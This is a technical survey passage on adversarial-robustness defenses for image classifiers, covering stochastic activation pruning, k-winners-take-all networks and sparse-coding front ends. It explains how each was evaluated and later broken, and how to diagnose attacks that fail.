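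SAP resembles dropout, a training technique that turns off units at random with equal probability. SAP is more likely to keep units with large activations, so it does much less harm than dropout when added to a network that was trained without it. Dropout gave little robustness in the same experiments. Dhillon and colleagues suspected this was because training with dropout teaches a network to compute nearly the same function whichever units are missing.

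### The argument from game theory

Dhillon and colleagues describe defense as a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The defender picks a probability distribution π over pruned versions of the network, and the attacker picks a distribution ρ over perturbations within the budget:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi,\;\delta\sim\rho}\big[L(M_p(\theta),\,x+\delta,\,y)\big].$$

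M_p(θ) is the network after one particular random pruning p. In games like this, a predictable player usually does worse than one who randomizes, so the best π generally involves chance.

Later theory supports using randomization as a defense. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, there is a randomized one with lower worst-case risk. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that the game between attacker and classifier always has at least an approximate equilibrium when both may randomize.

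But none of this favours SAP in particular. Dhillon and colleagues chose their sampling rule because it preserves accuracy; they did not derive it by solving the game. The proof in *Randomization matters* mixes a classifier with a second one designed to withstand the best attack on the first, so that the two have different weaknesses. SAP's pruned networks all come from the same weights and probably share most of their weaknesses. An attacker who finds a perturbation that fools nearly all of them doesn't need to predict which one will run.

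Dhillon and colleagues also tried other kinds of randomness, including noise on the weights, noise on the activations and random pruning of the weights. None of these matched SAP, and they left open why. If unpredictability had been enough, at least some of these should have worked too.

### The original evaluation

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier that labeled 89.8% of clean images correctly. Dhillon and colleagues state budgets in brightness levels from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4 is roughly 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

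Most of their attacks took a single step with the fast gradient sign method. They averaged 100 gradients over random prunings, which is effectively EOT. Compared with the dense network, SAP-100 raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points at a budget of 1, by 16.3 at 2 and by 12.8 at 4. It lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on clean images and by 5.2 points at a budget of 16. Averaging more gradients strengthened the attack, but even with 1,000 of them SAP was still more accurate than the dense network at budgets of 1 and 2. The 1,000-gradient attack took about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors.

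They also ran an iterative attack that moved each pixel by one level per step. It averaged only 10 gradients at each step because of the cost. In one version the attacker computed gradients on the pruned network, and in another on the dense network, without any pruning:

| Budget | Dense network | SAP-100, gradients from SAP-100 | SAP-100, gradients from the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
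| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

These results show two symptoms of gradient masking. At a budget of 4, an attacker who ignored the defense lowered accuracy to 50.8%, while one who took it into account lowered it only to 76.7%. At a budget of 2, SAP-100 kept about 73% accuracy against the single-step attack but 80.2% against the iterative one. Averaging 10 gradients instead of 100 may explain part of this second gap.

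Dhillon and colleagues attributed the weakness of the iterative attack to noisy gradients, and they were probably right. If so, the 76.7% measures how weak the attack was. RobustML, a public list of defenses and independent tests of them, records SAP's claim as the more cautious 51% accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

SAP also seemed to help adversarially trained networks at larger perturbation budgets. Dhillon and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images, made with a budget of 2. Its accuracy was 75.0% on clean images and 67.5% at a budget of 4. Adding SAP-100 after training lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and made little difference at small budgets, but it raised accuracy by 7.8 points at a budget of 16 and 7.9 at 32.

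Tramèr and colleagues later found that many combinations of this kind are less robust than adversarial training alone, usually because the new component weakens the attack that generates the training examples. That problem doesn't arise here, since Dhillon and colleagues trained the network without SAP. However, they tested the combination only with single-step attacks, and masked gradients could easily produce an apparent gain of eight points against those.

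A smaller experiment added SAP to agents that play Atari games. SAP lowered their scores on unaltered screens in every game, by 4.5% to 65.8%, and raised them in almost every test with perturbed screens. One score rose by 3,426%, probably because the undefended agent scored so little under attack.

### The 2018 attack and its flaw

Athalye and colleagues examined SAP along with other ICLR 2018 defenses and classed it as a case of stochastic gradients. They wrote their own version of the defense and attacked it with PGD, using EOT with ten random prunings per step. They also had to keep some gradients from exploding, because SAP divides by q_j, which is close to zero for weak units.

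Athalye and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015, about the budget at which SAP's reported accuracy was 51%, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. They criticized the original evaluation for taking only a single step, overlooking its iterative test. That test averaged the same number of gradients as their attacks but took at most four steps at the reported budgets, whereas theirs took at least 100. This suggested that a longer attack had been enough to break SAP.

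That conclusion rested on a flawed re-implementation of SAP. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported that the flaw made SAP weaker than it really was. Dhillon had led the work on the defense, and Carlini had helped to attack it.

Athalye and colleagues had also tried a stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%. But they ran this test on the same copy, so it could not reveal the flaw.

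When Dhillon and Carlini applied SAP correctly, the 2018 attack no longer worked. The published evidence that SAP was broken had therefore been invalid for two years, although SAP did turn out to be breakable.

### Breaking the correct version

Dhillon and Carlini then attacked the correct version with BPDA. They kept the pruning in the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, so that gradients flowed through every unit. Accuracy fell to 0.1%.

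This substitution suits SAP because the average of M(h)_j over many draws is exactly h_j. The derivative of that average with respect to h_j is therefore 1, the same as for the identity function that BPDA puts in SAP's place. For a single layer, leaving out the pruning gives the exact gradient of the layer's average output, without the noise from random pruning.

Averaging gradients over random prunings need not give the gradient of the average output, however many prunings the attacker samples. The EOT formula assumes that the probability of each random outcome doesn't depend on the input. In SAP it does, because a stronger activation is more likely to survive. An attacker who holds the surviving set fixed and differentiates h_j/q_j misses this effect, which accounts for most of the gradient for a weak unit.

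Unit 4 in the example shows how large the error can be. Raising its activation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its value when it survives only from 2.70 to about 2.76. The increase mainly makes the unit survive more often, 21.7% of the time instead of 18.5%. The averaged gradient puts the unit's effect on its own output at about 0.12 instead of the correct 1. An attacker could avoid this bias by treating q_j as a constant, but the gradients would still be noisy. The bias may be one reason the 2018 attack failed against the correct defense, though Dhillon and Carlini's results do not isolate its effect.

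### Why the dense network's gradients were enough

Attacks using gradients computed without the pruning fooled the pruned network on nearly every image. The network was still vulnerable in the same directions, and SAP had only made them harder to find from the pruned network's own gradients.

The rescaling helps explain this. In the earlier example, 100 small shifts add up to 0.5 at some readout. If a layer discarded half of them at random without rescaling the rest, the total would fall to about 0.25. SAP enlarges the ones it keeps to compensate, so the total is still 0.5 on average. The pruning also adds random variation around that average, but Dhillon and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over several passes, which removes much of the variation.

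This calculation is exact only for one layer followed by a linear readout. In a deep network, later layers respond nonlinearly to the noise, so the pruned network's average output differs somewhat from the dense network's. The 0.1% accuracy suggests this difference gave very little protection.

SAP's failure is therefore stronger evidence against randomness as a defense than against sparsity. A layer that kept only 2% of its units and didn't rescale them would behave very differently, and SAP's results don't show whether it would be robust.

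Randomness can help when a defense doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. Randomized smoothing, for example, averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input and gives a probabilistic guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the result. Researchers still propose randomized defenses without such guarantees. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) acknowledges the approach's known limits but calls it flexible and inexpensive. Its defense runs graphics processors below their normal voltage to cause random errors during training, then uses the trained network without randomness.

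### Errors in re-implemented defenses

A mistake in reproducing a defense can make an attack look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues addressed this risk in the slides for their 2018 conference talk, under the heading "Did we get it right?" They said they had reproduced each defense's original results against the original attacks and had shown their findings to the defenses' designers. They also acknowledged that they might still be wrong, and pointed to their public code.

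The first two precautions did not catch the flaw in the copy of SAP. Reproducing the original results is a weak check, because a faulty copy can hold up about as well as the real defense against a weak attack. Comparing the copy with the original part by part would be a more direct check, for example by giving both the same activations and counting how many units each one keeps. Publishing the code at least made it easier for others to find such a flaw later.

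Attackers often have to write their own version of a defense. Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for four of the defenses in their 2018 study, and SAP was not one of them. Even published code is often unusable. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on defenses with public code to test whether language models could break the defenses. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They warn that a successful attack on one of their reproductions does not definitively show that the original defense is broken, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

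## k-winners-take-all networks

A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network also switches off most of its units, but by a fixed rule instead of at random. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Xiao and colleagues presented the defense at ICLR 2020 as a drop-in replacement for the ReLU and reported that it made image classifiers more robust with or without adversarial training.

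Xiao and colleagues knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken defenses that hide the gradient, and they hoped to resist such attacks by making the gradient undefined. They argued that the output of a k-WTA network jumps so often as the input changes that an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. They aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find and did not claim to remove them. Tramèr and colleagues chose to attack this defense partly because its success would have contradicted the common view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw. Their attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network from about 50% to 0.16%.

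### How the activation works

Write y for the N values that a layer computes. The k-WTA function is

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values in } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With k = 2, a k-WTA layer turns the values (0.9, −0.4, 1.3, 0.2) into (0.9, 0, 1.3, 0). A ReLU would also keep the 0.2, because it compares each value only with zero. In a k-WTA layer, a unit's output can drop to zero even when its own input stays the same, if another unit's input rises enough to push it out of the top k.

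Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio γ for the whole network instead of a single k. A layer with N values keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them. Most of their results use γ = 0.1 or γ = 0.2.

An image classifier consists mostly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position and produce one map of values per filter. Xiao and colleagues found that a single competition across the whole layer worked best, rather than a separate one within each map. A change in one corner of the image can therefore set to zero a unit that responds to the opposite corner. The widest layers of a ResNet-18 built for CIFAR-10 produce 64 maps of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 values, of which the layer keeps 6,553 at γ = 0.1.

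These networks train with the usual methods, but training converges slowly when γ is 0.2 or less. Each image then uses only a small part of the network, and different images use different parts. Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by incremental fine-tuning. To reach γ = 0.1 without adversarial training, they trained for 50 passes through the data at γ = 0.2, then lowered γ by 0.005 after every two passes, which took another 40 passes.

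### Small changes and large jumps

A k-WTA layer is linear as long as the set of winners stays the same, so a k-WTA network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. Unlike a ReLU network's output, which is continuous, a k-WTA network's output generally jumps when the set of winners changes.

A jump occurs when the k-th largest value and the next one cross. Call the two units i and j, and let x\* be the value they share at the crossing. If W_i and W_j are the weights that connect them to the next layer, then the input to that layer suddenly changes by

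$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^{*}.$$

A k-WTA layer can amplify a small change in its units by discarding a unit that would have nearly cancelled the winner's contribution to the output. For example, a layer might have two units with values 1.00 and 0.99, which the next layer weights by +3 and −3. With k = 1, only the first unit passes, and the output is +3.00. If an attacker raises the second unit by 0.02, to 1.01, only the second passes, and the output becomes −3.03. With ReLUs, both units pass in both cases, and the output moves from 0.03 to −0.03. The same change moves the k-WTA output by 6.03 and the ReLU output by 0.06.

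This is the same support problem as in the wavelet front end. Marzi and colleagues needed the set of survivors to stay fixed, but Xiao and colleagues wanted it to change, and they preferred a small γ partly because it makes the jumps larger. A smaller γ leaves fewer winners, which raises the k-th largest value, and the jump is proportional to that value.

The amplification occurs even without unlucky weights. For example, a layer might have 10,000 units with independent, normally distributed values and keep the largest 10%. Adding random noise one-hundredth as large as the values replaces about 7 of the 1,000 winners. These swaps change the layer's output by about 8% of its length, whereas the same noise changes a ReLU layer's output by about 1%. If the next layer has random weights and also keeps 10%, its output changes by about 25%. Trained networks are not random, so these figures only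 illustrate how the effect compounds.

Xiao and colleagues expected k-WTA to resist BPDA, an attack that replaces a troublesome step with a smooth one when computing gradients. They knew of no smooth function that approximates k-WTA well. Even if one existed, they argued, an attacker would need it in every layer, and the errors would build up until the estimated gradient was useless.

### The theorem on dense discontinuities

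Xiao and colleagues' main theorem says that, in a wide enough layer, even a small change to the input changes the list of winners. It concerns a single layer before training, with l units, m inputs, random normally distributed weights W and no offsets. Write 𝒜(Wx) for the list of winners on input x. Multiplying x by a positive number doesn't affect this list, so only the part of a change at right angles to x counts. Call that part Δx, so that the changed input is x′ = c(x + Δx) for some number c. If

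$$l \;\ge\; C\,\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for a large enough constant C, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{A}(Wx') \ne \mathcal{A}(Wx) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \frac{\|\Delta x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \ge \beta .$$

In a wider layer, a smaller β satisfies the condition, so a smaller change is certain to alter the list.

With realistic numbers, the condition requires an enormous layer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they are all about 0.5, changing each by 8/255 corresponds to a β of about 0.004. At γ = 0.1, the theorem then requires at least 120 million units, even if C is only 1. The widest layers of ResNet-18 have 65,536 units. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements confirm that real k-WTA networks jump at far smaller changes, but the theorem doesn't establish this for networks of that size.

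Moreover, the theorem guarantees only that the winners change, so the resulting jump in the network's output can still produce a wrong label.

An attacker's software can still return a gradient. The gradient is undefined only at a jump, and an input almost never lies exactly there. Everywhere else the network is locally linear and has an ordinary gradient, but an attacker has difficulty using it because it is correct only for the current linear piece, which is tiny.

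A second theorem explains why such a discontinuous network can be trained. If a layer is wide enough, then with high probability no two training images share any winners. Training can then adjust the weights for each image almost independently, and Xiao and colleagues show that a network with one such layer could fit any labels. In practice, the sets of winners overlap somewhat. But if images with different winners are learned almost independently, learning the label of one image may do little to determine the label of a slightly altered copy. This could be a source of adversarial examples, and the theorem doesn't address it.

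### The claimed robustness

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Their PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.003 from a random start. They also used an iterative attack with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and a transfer attack with examples built on another network, VGG-19. At γ = 0.1 the accuracies were:

| Training | Activation | Clean | PGD | Momentum | Carlini–Wagner | Transfer |
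|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Natural | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 73.4% |

They took the lowest figure in each row as the robust accuracy. By this measure, replacing ReLU with k-WTA seemed to raise robust accuracy from 0% to 13.1% with natural training (on clean images only) and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training. Two other forms of adversarial training showed similar gains of 5.2 and 7.5 percentage points. The pattern was the same for two other architectures and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On MNIST, a naturally trained k-WTA network kept 62.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, while the ReLU network fell to 0%.

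Lowering γ to about 0.1 raised robust accuracy with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Below that, robust and clean accuracy both fell sharply. Xiao and colleagues had expected robust accuracy to peak because a smaller γ makes the jumps larger but also spaces them further apart.

### Warning signs in the evaluation

The most serious gap was the lack of query-based attacks. Xiao and colleagues tested only transfer attacks in the black-box setting. Because these did less damage than the white-box attacks, they concluded that k-WTA did not show the symptom Athalye and colleagues had warned of, in which a black-box attack beats a white-box one. This comparison is informative only if the black-box attack is strong, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks often aren't. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so these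 attacks can't disprove a claim of roughly 50% robust accuracy or less. Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.7% for the adversarially trained network.

Xiao and colleagues described examples built on an independently trained copy of the target as the strongest black-box attack. Their results contradict this for the naturally trained k-WTA network. Examples from a second k-WTA network left it with 71.2% accuracy, whereas examples from an ordinary ReLU network left it with 61.2%. The same attack between two ReLU networks left only 4.8%. A likely reason is that PGD already worked poorly on the k-WTA copy, so it produced few good examples to transfer.

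The white-box attacks also had problems. They ran only once, for 20 to 40 steps, although repeating an attack from new starting points can lower accuracy by 10 points or more. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks search for a change with a small ℓ2 norm, but the evaluation limited the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Tramèr and colleagues would have expected these two attacks to do much worse than those designed for ℓ∞, but the results were often close. Carlini–Wagner even beat PGD against the adversarially trained ReLU network, which suggests that PGD was not at full strength.

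Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface so jagged that, in their words, the estimated gradient is "hardly useful for adversarial searches". They attributed the defense's success to this jaggedness, but it explains equally well why their attacks might have missed existing adversarial examples. They did not plot accuracy against the size of the allowed perturbation, which is one of the simplest ways to expose gradient masking.

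### Smoothing the loss

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 models with γ = 0.1, one naturally and one adversarially trained. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly and did not reliably improve, though the attack found some adversarial examples, seemingly by chance.

They then moved away from a clean image in a random direction, in steps so small that the largest change was 0.1%, and recorded how far the correct label's score exceeded the runner-up's. This lead stayed almost constant over a short distance, jumped to a new level, stayed there and jumped again. Almost all of the change comes from these jumps, but a gradient describes only the slope of the attacker's current level and contains no information about the next jump.

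The remedy is to attack a blurred version of the loss. Let δ be random noise, drawn for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed loss is the average loss over noisy copies of the image:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta,\,y)\big].$$

This average has no jumps, even though L does, because moving x slightly carries only a few of the noisy copies across any particular jump. Tramèr and colleagues set σ to 8/255, so a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, the same as the largest change the attacker may make. The gradient of L_σ therefore describes the overall trend in L over the distances that matter to an attack.

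They estimated this gradient from 20,000 noisy copies at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the naturally trained network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. They give the original claim for the second network as 50.0%, but Xiao and colleagues reported 50.7%. They did not attack the SVHN or MNIST models, but nothing about those models suggests that they would have done better.

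Xiao and colleagues' argument about BPDA also doesn't apply to this attack. They considered an attacker who approximates each k-WTA layer separately and accumulates errors from one layer to the next. Smoothing avoids these errors because it treats the whole network as a single function and adds noise only to its input.

The attack finds adversarial examples that the original PGD test missed, but it takes far more computation, using two million noisy copies per image compared with 40 gradients. That matters to a researcher who evaluates thousands of images, but much less to an attacker who needs only one.

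### Two ways to estimate the slope

Tramèr and colleagues describe their estimate in two ways that don't match. They propose a black-box attack based on finite differences, meaning differences between the loss at nearby points, and the conference version of their paper states that they used finite differences. But the formula in both versions averages gradients:

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,y)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j,y)\big],$$

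where M is 20,000 and the sum runs over M/2 random draws, each used with both signs. A finite-difference estimate with the same number of samples would be

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j,y)-L(x-\delta_j,y)\big].$$

Here the attacker compares the loss at two opposite points and moves along δ_j in proportion to the difference. This requires only the model's scores, not its weights.

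For a smooth loss, both estimates approach the same direction as M grows. With jumps they do not. Suppose that x is a single number and that L jumps by J_i at the point t_i. Then the slope of the smoothed loss is

$$L_\sigma'(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L'(x+\delta)\big] + \sum_i J_i\,p_\sigma(t_i-x),$$

where p_σ is the probability density of the noise. The first term is the average slope between the jumps. The second term adds up the jumps, giving most weight to those near x. Averaging gradients yields only the first term, because no sample ever lands exactly on a jump. Finite differences capture both, because the two points they compare can lie on opposite sides of a jump.

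In the two-unit example, suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the second unit, whose value is 0.99. The output's slope with respect to that unit is −3 when the unit wins, which happens in 46% of the draws, and zero when it loses, so the average gradient is about −1.4. But the output also drops by 6 when the second unit overtakes the first, which adds another −23.8 to the slope of the smoothed output. That slope is therefore about −25.2, eighteen times the average gradient.

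The averaged gradient can even have the wrong sign. If a loss falls by 0.1 between jumps and rises by 0.3 at each jump, it increases overall, but every gradient is negative. The 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning had a similar flaw, because its averaged gradients did not account for stronger activations being more likely to survive pruning.

The printed formula may well be a mistake, because it pairs each draw with its opposite and divides by σ. Both steps are standard in finite-difference methods but serve little purpose in a plain average of gradients. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for a library of security tests, adapts the attack and describes it as based on finite differences. But *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes a white-box attack with a special averaging technique and says that Tramèr and colleagues only hypothesized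 about a query-based one. The two accounts differ on how much the attacker had to know, but the defense failed in either case, since the altered images fooled the network.

Finite differences would explain why the attack needed so many samples. Each pair of points gives the slope in only one direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Even if the loss were linear, a gradient estimate from 10,000 pairs would typically be about 29 degrees off the true gradient. An estimate from the 300 samples that SecML-Torch uses would be more than 70 degrees off. An attack can still make progress with such an estimate, but it needs more steps.

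### Why adversarial training made less difference than usual

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which used ordinary adversarial training, kept about 47% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. A network adversarially trained with k-WTA kept 0.16% under attack. The attacks were not identical, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Adding k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training and lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9%.

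The cause is probably the attack used during training. Xiao and colleagues generated training examples with eight steps of PGD. On a k-WTA network, even 400 steps find adversarial examples only by luck, so most of the training images were probably far from the worst case. Training on them would therefore have done little to protect the network against a stronger attack.

If adversarial training uses a weak attack, the network can also lower its training loss by making adversarial examples harder for that attack to find, instead of by classifying them correctly. Xiao and colleagues observed that adversarial training narrowed the range of the loss around an image but left the loss surface as spiky as before. This is consistent with the training having failed to remove the jumps that the masking depends on.

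Tramèr and colleagues also raise the possibility that the jumps themselves create adversarial examples. Even if an image lies well inside the region that a smooth network would classify correctly with high confidence, a change of winners could shift the score enough to change the label. Their results don't separate this effect from that of weak training examples, and both may contribute.

In principle, one could repeat the adversarial training with the smoothed attack. Xiao and colleagues trained for 80 passes through 50,000 images, so eight PGD steps per image would make 32 million attack steps. If each step needed 20,000 noisy copies, the total would be 640 billion evaluations. A smoothed attack that takes less compute might suffice, but the result would have to beat ordinary adversarial training, which needs no smoothing.

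### Black-box and automated tests

Mahmood and colleagues tested k-WTA and eight other recent defenses against an attacker who doesn't know the weights. They used six standard methods to build adversarial examples on a substitute network. In the weaker version of the attack, the substitute learns from the original training images and labels. In the stronger version, called adaptive, the attacker has the defended model label the images and trains the substitute on those labels, to make the two networks more similar. They varied how much of the training data the adaptive attacker had, from 1% to 100%.

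They scored each defense by the percentage points of accuracy it added over an undefended network under the same attack. Seven of the nine defenses added less than 25 points. The experiments left out adversarial training to measure what each defense contributed alone, so they do not test the 50.7% claim.

They also did not fill the main gap in the original evaluation, because they excluded attacks that rely on queries alone. Their reason was that even slight randomness in a model can defeat such attacks. This is fair for several of the nine defenses, but k-WTA is deterministic. Attacking through a substitute network is also a less direct test of a function with so many jumps, since the substitute has to learn the function's overall behavior without being able to copy each jump.

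AutoAttack includes a query-based attack, Square Attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines Square Attack with two versions of PGD that need no manual settings and FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change. The PGD versions and FAB follow gradients for 100 steps per run and would face the same tiny plateaus that stopped ordinary PGD. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so jumps don't disrupt it in the same way. The paper reports that some attacks in the ensemble fail badly on certain classifiers but that at least one always works well.

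This makes AutoAttack a much better first test of k-WTA than the attacks Xiao and colleagues used. But none of its four attacks averages the loss over a neighbourhood, the step that reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Tramèr and colleagues leave two attacks that need less computation as exercises for the reader. The first runs gradient descent directly on a smooth approximation of k-WTA, though Xiao and colleagues had thought such an approximation unlikely to exist. The second builds adversarial examples on a network with a larger γ, whose output fluctuates less, and transfers them to the sparser network. A similar attack had already worked against stochastic activation pruning, using gradients from the unpruned network.

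### Diagnosing a failed attack

The k-WTA case offers several ways to tell whether a failed attack means that the model is robust or that the attack is broken.

The check that takes the least effort is to record the loss at every step. On an ordinary network, PGD raises the loss quickly and then levels off. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. If it fluctuates without a trend, as it did for k-WTA, more steps are unlikely to help much. Plotting the loss along a straight line away from the image shows the cause. A smooth curve suggests that the gradients are informative, whereas flat stretches separated by jumps mean that the attacker needs smoothing or queries.

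Another check is whether the attack returns the best image it found or only the last one. This makes little difference on a smooth loss, but on a jagged one the last image is close to a random pick. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of landing on an adversarial example, an attack that returned only the last image would succeed 1% of the time, while one that kept any adversarial example it found would succeed 63% of the time. SecML-Torch's tutorial calls the first attack's result a silent failure and cites Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues' *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022).

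The tutorial shows the difference on an adversarially trained k-WTA network with γ = 0.1. Out of five test images, a PGD attack that returned the last image fooled the network on none, a version that kept the best image fooled it on two, and the smoothed attack fooled it on four. Five images are far too few to estimate robust accuracy, but the order of the results matches the explanation above.

Finally, an evaluator can raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give them all the same label, which is right for only one in ten CIFAR-10 images. If measured accuracy stays above 10% at that budget, the attack has failed, and its results at smaller budgets are not reliable either.

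## Learned sparse-coding front ends and lateral competition

Wavelet front ends describe every image with the same fixed patterns. A sparse-coding front end instead learns overlapping patterns from images.

Bakiskan and colleagues keep only the few learned patterns that best match each image patch. Their 2021 front end kept 37.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, somewhat less than adversarial training. Other groups use lateral competition, in which active units inhibit units with similar patterns. One such family, LCANets, was not very robust when its designers attacked it with full knowledge of the sparse layer.

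### From an image patch to a sparse code

The front end divides a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each containing 48 numbers. A new patch starts every two pixels, which gives 225 patches, and most pixels belong to four of them.

Bakiskan and colleagues first learn a dictionary D of 500 patterns, called atoms, from clean images without labels. Each atom has length one. The learning procedure looks for atoms, and a code α for each patch x, that minimize the sum over all patches of

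$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x-D\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\alpha\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the patch. The second penalizes large coefficients and drives most of them to zero. Once the dictionary is fixed, the defended system processes an image in five steps:

1. It projects each patch onto every atom, giving 500 coefficients c_l = d_lᵀx.
2. It keeps the T coefficients with the largest magnitudes and sets the others to zero. The main results use T = 15, or 3% of the dictionary.
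3. It sets any survivor below a threshold to zero and reduces the rest to their signs, +1 or −1.
4. A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns the resulting array of 15 by 15 by 500 values into one the size of the original image.
5. A ResNet-32 classifier assigns the label.

The decoder does not try to reconstruct the image. Bakiskan and colleagues train it together with the classifier on clean, labeled images.

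The threshold depends on the atom and on the budget ε that the defense is meant to withstand:

$$\bar c_l=\begin{cases}\mathrm{sign}(c_l)\,\|d_l\|_1 & \text{if } |c_l|\ge \beta\,\varepsilon\,\|d_l\|_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \beta=3 .$$

The factor ‖d_l‖₁ in the output gives more weight to atoms that had to pass a higher threshold. It is optional, since the decoder can learn such weights itself.

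### What each step denies the attacker

As with wavelets, an ℓ∞ attacker can change coefficient l by at most ε‖d_l‖₁. For an atom spread evenly over all 48 values, ‖d_l‖₁ is 6.93, so at ε = 8/255 the largest change is about 0.22. Without the later steps, small changes to all 500 of a patch's coefficients could reach the classifier. The top-T rule passes only 15 coefficients per patch.

Those 15 could still carry the perturbation, which quantization is meant to prevent. The threshold is three times the largest possible change to a coefficient. If that change is one unit, a coefficient of five units can fall to four, but its output stays the same. An attacker would have to move a coefficient by at least six units to turn a +1 into a −1, which the budget doesn't allow. Only coefficients between two and four units can cross the threshold.

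The attacker can also change which atoms make the top 15. Suppose atom i has just made the list and atom j has just missed it, and write s_i and s_j for the signs of their coefficients. The attacker can swap them, considering this patch alone, if

$$|c_i|-|c_j| < \varepsilon\,\|s_i d_i-s_j d_j\|_1 .$$

For two atoms at right angles, each spread evenly over the patch, the right-hand side is again about 0.22. Even if the top 15 coefficients were spread over the range from 1 to 2, neighbours in rank would be only about 0.07 apart, so swaps within a single patch should be common. But because the patches overlap, a pixel change that causes a useful swap in one patch may prevent one in an overlapping patch.

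Both kinds of change make the output jump. Between jumps, quantization keeps the code constant, so the network's true gradient is exactly zero. A k-WTA network has a nonzero gradient between its jumps, though it may be misleading. To get a nonzero gradient through the quantized front end, an attacker has to replace part of it with a smoother function.

### Accuracy beside adversarial training

Bakiskan and colleagues compared the front end with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. All models used the same ResNet-32 classifier. The white-box attacks took 40 steps from each of 100 random starts. The attack in the second ℓ∞ column used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the correct label's score with the highest wrong one.

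| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, Carlini–Wagner loss | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 42.03% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% | 42.87% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse front end, T = 15 | 85.45% | 37.33% | 37.35% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The front end was about 5 percentage points less robust than the adversarially trained models under ℓ∞ attacks, but 6 to 10 points more accurate on clean images. It did better under the ℓ2 budget and much better under the ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that every attack has to work by switching entries of the sparse code on or off.

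The ℓ2 and ℓ1 comparisons favour the front end because both baselines were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. A model adversarially trained for the ℓ2 budget would have been a harder test. The ℓ1 attack may also have been weak. As printed, its update spreads each step over all pixels in proportion to the gradient, but changing only the pixel with the largest gradient raises the loss fastest under an ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 figures could therefore be too high for every model in the table.

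### The designers' attacks

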